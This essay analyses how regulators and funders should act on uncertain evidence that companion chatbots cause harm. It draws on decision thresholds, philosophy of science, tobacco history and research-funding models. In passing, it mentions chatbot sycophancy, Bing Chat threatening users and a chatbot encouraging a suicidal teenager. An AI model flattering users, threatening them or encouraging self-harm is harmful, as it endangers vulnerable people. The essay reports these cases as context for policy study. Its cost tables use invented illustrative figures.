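| Measure | A | B | Action threshold | Expected result per year at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | $1 million | $19 million | 5% | $7 million gain |
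| Less sycophancy | $120 million | $480 million | 20% | $120 million gain |
| Ban for minors | $120 million | $40 million | 75% | $56 million loss |

The same evidence justifies the first two measures but not the ban. A company may be right that the evidence is too weak for a ban, but that doesn't make it too weak for a warning. A campaigner who says there is enough evidence to act has to say which action.

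The thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. If minors were five times as vulnerable as other users, the ban would prevent 800 cases and its threshold would fall to 15%. But if the regulator had already required less sycophancy and this had prevented 30% of the cases among minors, a ban would prevent only 112 more. Its harms would then outweigh its benefits even if the harm from the technology were certain. The formula also weighs mild losses to a million teenagers against severe harm to 160. Someone who thinks that preventing lost enjoyment, however much, can never justify a death will reject that trade, and should argue for a much higher B.

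### When a study is worth the wait

Suppose a two-year study could settle whether the harm is real. The next table compares four policies over ten years, leaving out the cost of the study. For example, a regulator who waits for the study before requiring less sycophancy gains nothing for the first two years. There is a 40% chance that the harm is real, in which case the measure brings a net benefit of $480 million a year for the remaining eight years. The expected gain is therefore 0.4 × $480 million × 8 = $1,536 million.

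| Policy | Less sycophancy | Ban for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 |
| Act now and never review | $1,200 million gain | $560 million loss |
| Wait for the study, then decide | $1,536 million gain | $128 million gain |
| Act now, and reverse the measure if the study finds no harm | $1,776 million gain | $16 million gain |

The regulator should wait for the study before banning minors, but it should require less sycophancy while the study runs. Waiting to impose that requirement would be worse, though still better than imposing it and never checking whether it was necessary. So a call for more research is not automatically a reason to delay.

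The answer changes if the regulator can't reverse the measure. A needless rule would then mean a loss of A a year for all ten years, while waiting would still mean a loss of B a year for only two. The threshold for acting immediately rises to 10A / (10A + 2B), which for the measure to reduce sycophancy is 56% instead of 20%. At a probability of 40%, the regulator should therefore wait. Reversible measures need less proof for this reason. A company can undo a change to a chatbot's manner with an update, as OpenAI did within three days of releasing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Laws are harder to undo, although legislators can write an expiry date into them.

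The effects of delay can also be hard to reverse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives the early internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers warned about its weak security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student, infected 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial, and by then they were much harder to remove. Companion chatbots could likewise become harder to fix if teenagers come to organise their social lives around them, though nobody knows whether they will.

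Studies rarely settle a question, so it helps to ask which result would change the decision. Suppose the probability of harm is 40% and a small study has only 30% power and a 5% false positive rate. A null result would lower the probability to about 33%, and a significant result would raise it to 80%. Both are above the 20% threshold for requiring less sycophancy, so the regulator has no reason to delay that measure until the study is done. But a significant result would justify the ban. If the study had 80% power, a null result would lower the probability to about 12%, and the regulator should then drop the sycophancy rule but keep the warning.

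### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

The regulator in the example relies on scientists for the 40%. Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether scientists can supply such a number without making moral judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

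Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. After testing, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough to justify giving it to pet monkeys, but not to children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, either the vet or the doctor gets bad advice. The chatbot regulator would have the same problem if scientists told her only whether the harm was "established". She might drop the warning if they said it was not, and impose the ban if they said it was.

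Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take this risk throughout a study, long before anyone calculates a probability. In 1978, for example, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the EPA in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted different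 numbers of tumours each time, and the seven pathologists who did the 1990 review settled their disagreements by vote.

Classifying every doubtful growth as harmless may leave the public exposed to a dangerous chemical, while classifying them all as cancerous may burden industry needlessly. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but the livers of rats on the higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, which could reveal the dose. Researchers who decide whether a chat message is delusional have to make similar choices.

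Douglas is right that a reported probability can contain value judgments that the regulator never sees. But scientists can publish one count that includes the doubtful tumours and another that leaves them out, rather than resolve every doubtful case according to their own views on regulation. The regulator can then see how much depends on the choice. Scientists can't do this for every small decision in a study, but they can do it for the ones that change the conclusion. In Douglas's account, values help to decide which errors to risk, but they are not evidence that a hypothesis is true.

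Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. An adviser choosing between "possible" and "likely", for example, has to consider how officials will act on each word.

### Does precaution give an answer?

The precautionary principle is a popular alternative to weighing the two mistakes. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) contrasts a mild version with a strong one. In the mild version, which governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that might do harm. It appears in the Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting that included scientists, officials and environmental activists.

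Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. For example, a ban on companion chatbots might push some teenagers towards websites with fewer safeguards and deprive others of comfort during a crisis. A regulator who has to prove that a policy is safe before adopting it can neither impose the ban nor decide against it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks of a new technology more readily than the benefits they would lose without it.

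Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to the mild version of the precautionary principle. The Rio wording says only that uncertainty alone doesn't justify delay, and it covers only cost-effective measures. This fits the action threshold, which is below 100% for any measure that would do more good than harm if the danger were real. Sunstein also writes that even a low risk may justify regulation.

Jeffrey discusses another cautious rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the chatbot example, the worst outcome of a ban is losing $120 million, and the worst outcome of no ban is $160 million of preventable harm. Following the rule therefore means choosing the ban, even if the probability of harm were 1 in 1,000. Jeffrey calls the rule an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general policy, though he suspects it is sometimes appropriate. It makes more sense when nobody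 can estimate the probability of harm.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, 17 researchers published a short statement titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that significant legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also called for more transparency from developers, monitoring of harms after release, and a plan that matched possible future findings to policy responses.

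Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. A researcher can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but not its subtler associations or its effects on society. A record without disasters can also be misleading, as it was for the engineers of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

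Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Hiscott (2025) makes a similar case in *Smokescreen*.

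The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both positions fit the same formula, because A, the harm done by an unnecessary policy, is high for a highly committal policy and usually low for a reporting rule. But Bommasani and colleagues mention only one of the two harms in the formula. If a policy would do 100 units of harm when it was unnecessary, and its absence would do 900 when the danger was real, the threshold for acting is only a 10% chance that the danger is real, however committal the policy is.

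The example also supports starting with rules that produce evidence. If the regulator thought sycophancy was only 10% likely to be harmful, she would be right not to restrict it. But a restriction would then have a 10% chance of saving a net $480 million a year, so learning the truth would be worth up to $48 million for each year in which she could act on it. A reporting rule that provided the answer for less than that would be worthwhile.

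Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the burden of process rules as slight. They point out that the largest developers have already promised to do some of these things, but that doesn't show how heavy the burden would be for a small company. By their own standard, they also have to check whether the reports lead to better research or go unused. They are more convincing when they answer the fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. If that happens, they argue, it will be because the new information persuaded policymakers, and the public in a democracy shouldn't be shielded from information about what it is consuming.

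They also complain that five of the 17 signatories had ties to technology companies that the statement did not disclose. Readers were entitled to know about those ties, but they don't refute the argument, just as Fisher's consultancy didn't refute his.

An article in Transformer suggests a compromise in which governments commit in advance to restrictions that take effect only if specific evidence appears. For example, a regulator and a chatbot company could agree that the company would change its product if a trial of a certain size found a given increase in loneliness. Neither side could demand stronger evidence after seeing the result. The agreement would work only if someone ran the trial.

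### What tobacco adds, and who cites the evidence

The California report followed the governor's veto of SB 1047. Five of its leaders, lead writers and senior advisers had also signed the 2024 statement, yet the report relies heavily on the history of tobacco. The first federal warning on American cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this instead of a stronger warning, and they opposed a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Because a warning is such a small burden, the evidence had passed any sensible threshold for requiring one years before 1966.

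Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that governments should require companies to share what they know about risks, and should have outsiders verify it, even before the causal links are definitive. They say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and they note that many AI developers have published safety frameworks. They also count predictions as evidence, arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. But the physics of a bomb is well understood, so that prediction deserves much more confidence than predictions about how chatbots affect loneliness.

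Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations did in public comments on US AI policy, although companies that want policy to follow the evidence might be expected to supply it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies, using a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

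The companies' sparse citations count against the theory that they use public comments to bury regulators in technical information, and Tran and colleagues found little support for it. Their claim that the sparse citations conflict deeply with the companies' calls for evidence-based policy goes too far, because the study didn't check whether the businesses that cited little were the same ones that had called for more evidence. Nor did it check whether the citations supported the claims beside them, and a comment that cites two good trials is better than one that cites twenty blog posts. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited more than their members did. Companies can also influence officials through lobbying, which leaves no citations to count.

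### Moral panics, hindsight and benefits

If regulators issued a warning whenever the probability of harm just reached a 5% threshold, 19 out of 20 warnings would concern harmless products, and people would learn to ignore them. That is a cost of acting needlessly, so it belongs in A. If including it raised the cost of the chatbot warning from $1 million to $10 million, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the regulator should not issue the warning at a 40% probability of harm.

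Sunstein adds that people overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, and sometimes focus on how terrible an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager could have both effects. Critics can bring the threshold close to zero by claiming an enormous B. If failing to act would be a million times worse than acting needlessly, the threshold is about one in a million, and no study could show that the probability was lower than that. A company could raise the threshold in the same way by claiming that a modest rule would destroy its industry. Both sides need evidence for the size of the losses they claim, as well as for the probability of harm.

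Sceptics also object that tobacco is an example chosen with hindsight. People remember the alarm about cigarettes because it was right, but few remember the researchers who blamed herpes for cervical cancer. Learning how often such alarms are right would require studying a fair sample, including the forgotten ones. *The “Big Tobacco moment” of Social Media doesn’t exist*, a newsletter by the chief executive of the technology company Electe, argues that the comparison also fails because social media has many legitimate uses and the evidence against it is ambiguous.

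The history of tobacco shows how an industry can keep asking for proof, but it is almost no help in judging whether chatbots are harmful. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because it is reasonable to demand strong evidence before taking a costly step that can't be reversed. The cigarette companies were wrong to demand proof in the 1960s because the evidence already available justified a warning, and they would have been wrong even if smoking had later turned out to be harmless.

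Finally, a regulator who leaves a chatbot's benefits out of A will set the threshold too low. Some people say, for example, that a companion app helped keep them alive. But benefits can be as uncertain as harms, and a company that wants the regulator to discount unproven harms has to accept the same discount on unproven benefits. The ban costs $120 million only if minors gain that much from chatbots. If there is only a 50% chance that they do, and otherwise they gain nothing, the expected cost is $60 million and the threshold drops from 75% to 37.5%. A 40% probability of harm would then narrowly justify the ban.

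## Who should pay for the decisive studies

In the invented chatbot example, a study that let the regulator drop the sycophancy rule if the rule proved unnecessary was worth $576 million to the public over ten years. A chatbot company has much less reason to pay for it. If the study finds harm, the company may lose customers and lawsuits, and if it finds none, competitors can cite the result for free. Governments could make the companies pay, but whoever hands out the money can bias the research even if every researcher is honest.

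### Funding scientists whose methods suit the sponsor

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Holman and Bruner describe how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so cardiologists hoped that drugs to suppress it would prevent them. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs might make some patients worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, a test that took days or weeks instead of years.

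Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, and his method gradually became the standard. By the time a large randomised trial showed in 1989 that the drugs increased deaths, they had probably killed tens of thousands of people. Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with the companies, so they had not bought his opinion.

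To test whether this could happen without anyone being corrupted, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. The drug is slightly harmful, since 45% of patients recover with it and 50% without it. Each researcher uses a slightly different method, which may make the drug look better or worse than it is. They run experiments, share the results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of someone in the group, most likely someone who runs many experiments. The industry pays for extra experiments by any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.

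Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 experiments per round, and five of them use methods that tend to favor the industry. Without industry money, those five run 25% of the experiments and train 25% of the newcomers. If the industry pays each of them to run 100 more, they run 875 of the 2,000 experiments, or 44%. In the simulations, more industry money made the group less likely to reach the right conclusion, even though it never changed anyone's method.

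Public grants made matters worse when the funder rewarded productivity alone. If it supported anyone who ran more than 75 experiments, a researcher who ran 60 on her own and 20 with industry money would qualify, but an independent colleague who ran 60 would not. The group did much better when the funder did not count industry-funded experiments.

Real grant panels also judge quality, so this warning applies only to rewarding sheer output. The simulation also assumes that the sponsor prefers misleading methods. If a company favoured the most accurate method, its funding would spread accurate findings. The same process would operate if a foundation funded only researchers whose methods tend to find harm. A chatbot company could fund only excellent one-month trials of loneliness, and the resulting literature would be honest but contain almost nothing about psychosis.

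### Publicising true but selected results

A sponsor can also mislead people without funding any research. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner simulated scientists who compare treatment A, which works half the time, with a new treatment B, which works slightly more often. Policymakers start out doubting B. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only the results that favour A.

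If B works 55% of the time and each scientist tries it on 10 patients, about 26% of the experiments will have fewer than five successes. This gives the propagandist a steady supply of genuine results that make B look worse. The policymakers know that B works either 55% or 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies their odds that B is better by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides the odds by the same number. An experiment with four successes and six failures therefore cuts their odds by about a third. In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% sure that B was better while the policymakers became convinced of the opposite.

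Larger studies protect against this. Only about 13% of experiments with 100 patients would favour A, and fewer than 0.1% of those with 1,000 patients would. Consulting more scientists also helped the policymakers, but adding scientists they did not consult often made things worse, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

In a second version, the propagandist runs its own experiments and publishes only the favourable ones. Suppose it can afford 50 patients. A single study of 50 has about an 80% chance of producing nothing it wants to publish. If it instead runs 50 studies of one patient each, it can expect 22 or 23 failures. Publishing only those would divide a trusting reader's odds on B by about 90. Nobody would publish a study of one patient, but the example shows why a sponsor that can hide results should prefer many small studies to one large one.

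The model's weak point is that its policymakers treat the propagandist's results as an ordinary sample. A regulator who knows that a company has picked its evidence should discount it, but she can't tell by how much unless she knows what the company left out. This is a good argument for a public register of studies. Campaigners who circulate only alarming results can mislead her in the same way. Weatherall and colleagues also found that a well-meaning journalist who always reported one result for each side made the policymakers slower to accept the truth.

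### The funding effect in research on second-hand smoke

Simulations can show that these processes could bias a field, but not that they have. The funding effect is the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the industry. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) measured it in 106 reviews of research on second-hand smoke. Of these, 39 concluded that second-hand smoke is not harmful, and 29 of those 39 were by authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After allowing for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of concluding "not harmful" were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16 to 477, but even the lower end is a large difference.

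The count can't show that money changed anyone's mind. The industry may have sought out people who already doubted the danger, as the drug companies did with Morganroth. The authors may therefore have been honest, but a politician who read many reviews would be misled either way.

Research on e-cigarettes has a similar gap. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications in which 95% of the studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 8% of those funded by the tobacco industry. Potential harm is easy to find, since almost any inhaled chemical will damage cells at some dose, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how dangerous e-cigarettes are. The two groups of researchers may also have studied different questions.

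The 16 Cities Study shows how much the choice of question can matter. In 1994 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed strict limits on smoking at work. Its estimates of cancer risk came from non-smokers married to smokers, and to apply them to workplaces it assumed that people breathe at least as much smoke at work as at home. The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research was already paying for the 16 Cities Study, which tested that assumption. The study's 1,564 participants wore one air sampler at work and another for the rest of the day. Roger Jenkins, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and his colleagues reported that exposure was two to four times higher in homes with smoking than in workplaces with smoking.

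Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006) used internal industry documents to show, in *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, that R. J. Reynolds scientists had proposed and designed that study, and had collected and analysed its samples. More than half of the study's "smoking workplaces" restricted smoking to certain areas, and nicotine levels were 6.5 times higher in those that did not restrict it.

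Barnes and colleagues also regrouped the study's published figures to examine what a workplace smoking ban would achieve. Among people who lived with smokers, those who also worked around smoke breathed about twice as much smoke over the day as those who did not. Among people with smoke-free homes, those who worked around smoke breathed more than ten times as much. The industry had cited these data against a ban, but they suggest that a ban would have greatly reduced people's exposure.

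Jenkins (2007) replied in a letter titled *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* that he had described R. J. Reynolds's role to OSHA at length, that the original paper also described it, and that the data had been public since at least 2000. Barnes and colleagues (2007) answered in the same journal that these descriptions left out who had conceived and controlled the study. Jenkins is right that he never hid the funding, and OSHA's assumption did need testing. But disclosure doesn't fix the study's comparison, because a regulator can't tell from homes being smokier than offices whether removing smoke from offices would help.

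### Company money in AI research

A modest share of academic AI papers acknowledge funding from technology companies. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. Other researchers cite these papers unusually often, which could spread their sponsors' preferred methods. But most papers in the sample concern topics such as computer vision and language processing, so the figures are weak evidence about research on harm. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite a finding that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in top journals had an author with financial ties to a large technology company.

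The official shares are minimums because authors don't always declare their funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who had received its grants or fellowships, but a search turned up only 472 independent academic publications that acknowledged Meta's money. The gap is a reason to audit disclosures, but it doesn't measure how many people broke disclosure rules, because some recipients may have published nothing that needed an acknowledgement.

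Researchers at both companies and universities have paid little attention to how AI affects people once it is in use. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies and 6% from six leading universities dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Commercial motives are unlikely to fully explain this neglect, since the university figure is also low. Strauss and colleagues point out that university researchers can't see the usage data they would need.

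### What a decisive chatbot study would be

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode in a given year without using a chatbot, and regular use doubles that to 2 in 10,000. If p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, a randomised trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, the formula gives about 7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.00000001, or 235,000 people in each group. The researchers would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

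Real conditions would push the number up:

| Conditions | Cases per 10,000 in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies for a year and doctors record every case | 1 and 2 | 235,000 |
| The trial lasts three months | 0.25 and 0.5 | 940,000 |
| Half of those told to avoid chatbots use them anyway | 1.5 and 2 | 1.1 million |
| Doctors record one case in ten | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2.4 million |

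At the rates in the 2020 Facebook trial, paying two groups of 235,000 volunteers in a study of a six-week break would cost about $41 million. A year-long break would cost far more.

A chatbot company could run a trial of this size much more cheaply by staging a change to its product, since companies already run A/B tests of new versions. It could give a less sycophantic version to a million randomly chosen users as soon as that version is ready, and to another million a year later. If the users agreed, outside researchers could then link both groups to hospital records and count psychiatric admissions.

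A staged change would show whether reducing sycophancy prevents psychosis, but not whether chatbots cause it in other ways. Researchers could study chatbots in general by linking consenting users' usage records to national health registers and following those users for years. They would need to determine whether chatbot use was a cause of psychosis or an early symptom, because someone who is becoming ill may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. Sudden changes that users did not choose, such as the withdrawal of a popular model, could help with this.

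Researchers can start without waiting for any of this. Suppose 30% of people use chatbots heavily and heavy use doubles the risk. Then about 46% of patients with a first psychotic episode should be heavy users, and a case-control study of about 140 patients and 140 similar people without psychosis would have 80% power to detect the difference. Dated chat logs could replace the unreliable memories that worried critics of Doll and Hill. This design can't rule out confounding, so it would not be decisive, but it could show whether the larger study is worth its cost.

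### Consent and privacy

According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, journals routinely publish company experiments that no independent ethics board has approved, including some that aimed to alter people's emotions or votes. University researchers usually can't run such experiments, so they can't repeat them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that journals should require all researchers to get such approval.

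That is a sensible rule, but ethics boards should also consider what happens without a study. A company can change its chatbot for hundreds of millions of people overnight without asking them. It would be odd to object when the company gives the change to half of them first and checks whether it hurts anyone. The objection is stronger if the company already has good evidence that the new version is safer, because the people still using the old version would then face a known risk for the sake of research. An independent committee could check the results as they arrive and end the delay if one group was clearly doing worse.

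Linking chatbot accounts to medical records requires consent, and children also need a parent's permission. People who are becoming paranoid may be especially likely to refuse. Researchers should therefore ask for consent before assigning people to groups, so that refusals don't make the groups differ. The results might still not apply to those who refused.

The main comparison requires very little private information. Researchers need to know which version each person received and whether that person later went to hospital, but not what anyone wrote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest physical or virtual "clean rooms", like those that protect US census data, where researchers can analyse records but can't take copies away. An independent board, not the company, would decide who gets access.

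### Who pays, who chooses and who holds the data

Whoever pays for a study can influence it, but so can whoever chooses the questions, controls the data and decides what to publish.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who controls the key data | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company grants | Company | Company sets the topic | Company | Usually the researchers |
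| Center for Indoor Air Research, special projects | Tobacco companies | Tobacco companies | The center and its contractors | Authors, after industry review |
| Health Effects Institute | Government and vehicle makers | Independent scientists | Researchers and the institute | The institute, whatever the result |
| British gambling levy | Gambling companies, by law | Public research funders | Mostly gambling companies | Researchers |
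| Ordinary public grants | Taxpayers | Researchers and reviewers | Mostly companies | Researchers |
| EU data access | No money provided | Researchers, within limits | Company, which must share it | Researchers |

**Company grants** are quick and can come with data. In late 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, enough for several case-control studies but not for a trial of half a million people. The company's trial with MIT shows that such work can produce unflattering results. But a company can stop funding a researcher whose results it dislikes, as Winkle discovered, or end an internal project such as Mercury without publishing anything.

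Tobacco companies used an intermediary research body, but this did not make the research independent. The Center for Indoor Air Research had a scientific advisory board, yet its "directed" projects, including the 16 Cities Study, bypassed the board's peer review. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the center and two other industry bodies, and that a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating them.

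In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which had its own board. The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation because of the conflict of interest. Some journals reject all tobacco-funded papers. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (Iso, Matsuo and colleagues, 2018) announced one such ban. The tobacco industry's record makes these bans understandable, but they also exclude sound studies, and chatbot companies have no comparable record that would justify a ban on research they fund.

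The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study air pollution, is a more promising model. The EPA and the motor industry each pay about half of its core budget, and independent scientists select the projects. After a Harvard study linked air pollution to early deaths, industry critics in the 1990s attacked it and demanded its raw data, which included confidential health information. Harvard gave the data to the institute, whose reanalysis broadly confirmed the finding in 2000. Both sides had reason to trust the institute because they both funded it. The model's weakness is that either side could withdraw its money.

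The British gambling levy removes that option. Since April 2025 the law has required online gambling companies to pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and betting shops 0.5%. The Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators* reported that the government expected to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. Murray (2025), a government minister, told Parliament that the levy had raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

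Most of the research money goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public funder. The research budget for 2025–26 was £22.1 million, according to UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. The first awards paid for a national centre, 19 research partnerships and 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence. One partnership, at the University of St Andrews, received £150,000 for a year to prepare a bid for a £5 million project. UKRI bars companies that pay the gambling levy from receiving any of this money.

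Critics still saw room for industry influence. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reports that the call for proposals required partnerships with outside organisations and listed "industry" as an option. Campaigners also complained that some of the call's themes suited companies by focusing on gamblers instead of products. UKRI revised the call seven times. It said that working with gambling companies was never compulsory and would be allowed only when essential, and it promised to study both individuals and the structure of the industry.

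Some academics wanted to bar anyone who had recently taken money from GambleAware, which gambling companies had funded voluntarily. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that this would exclude nearly every established researcher in the field. Holman and Bruner's simulation suggests that UKRI could compromise by letting these researchers apply but not counting their industry-funded work. UKRI could also reserve money for newcomers and for methods that the industry had neglected.

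The levy pays for research but doesn't give researchers access to the betting companies' records. **Ordinary public grants** don't provide access to company records either, and they offer much less money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for research on misinformation totalled $267 million over four years. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of Meta's spending goes on building products, but 1% of Meta's total would still be $438 million in a single year.

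**Mandated access** gives researchers data but no money. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including to mental health. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The law covers a chatbot only if it qualifies as a very large online platform or search engine.

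Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this an essential first step, but warn that companies may supply poor data, as Meta did in the Social Science One programme. Outside auditors should therefore be able to compare what researchers receive with the original records. Strauss and colleagues add that companies may need some legal protection when they share data, since evidence of harm could be used to sue them. That protection should cover only the act of sharing, or companies could escape liability for the harm by handing over their files.

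Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suggest that companies should have to disclose which experiments they run on users, even if they can keep the results private for a time. A register of experiments would have revealed Mercury's existence before any lawsuit did. The researchers recognise that companies might respond by doing less research. A regulator could prevent that by requiring large chatbot companies to monitor certain outcomes, such as signs of psychosis, so that they could no longer protect themselves by not looking for harm.

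### Should the companies pay?

The polluter-pays principle holds that whoever causes pollution should bear its costs. Even if nobody has shown that chatbots cause harm, there is a good reason for the companies that sell them to pay for the studies, whatever the results. A company that sells a product before anyone knows its long-term effects collects the revenue while its users carry the risk. Drug makers already pay for trials of medicines that turn out to be harmless, and nobody considers that a punishment.

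The cost need not be large. In Britain, a fifth of the 1.1% levy goes to research, so an online betting company pays 22p for research out of every £100 it keeps. If chatbot companies earned $50 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million. Even if they passed all of it on, a $20 subscription would cost two cents more. Independent bookmakers objected to paying the same rate as larger rivals, and small AI companies could reasonably object too, so the levy should start above a certain revenue. The levy would miss models that people download and run themselves, which may earn their developers nothing and leave no central records.

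A levy creates its own conflicts of interest. If the research leads to rules that shrink the industry, the levy raises less money and the researchers' budget shrinks too. Researchers who are paid for as long as a question stays unsettled may also be slow to call it settled, whether the evidence points to harm or to safety. Funding specific studies, each with a fixed budget and an end date, would reduce both problems.

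Taxpayers could pay instead, since everyone benefits from the knowledge. But a government that hopes to attract AI companies may not want alarming results either, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the United States has been cutting its funding for research on social media and misinformation. Splitting the cost, as the Health Effects Institute does, makes the research less dependent on either source, provided the companies' half is compulsory.

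Companies would probably advertise their payments as a sign of responsibility, as gambling companies did with their voluntary donations. Paying for a study is not evidence that a product is safe, and it shouldn't give a company a say over the study's design. But companies and campaign groups should both be able to criticise the design publicly before the study starts.
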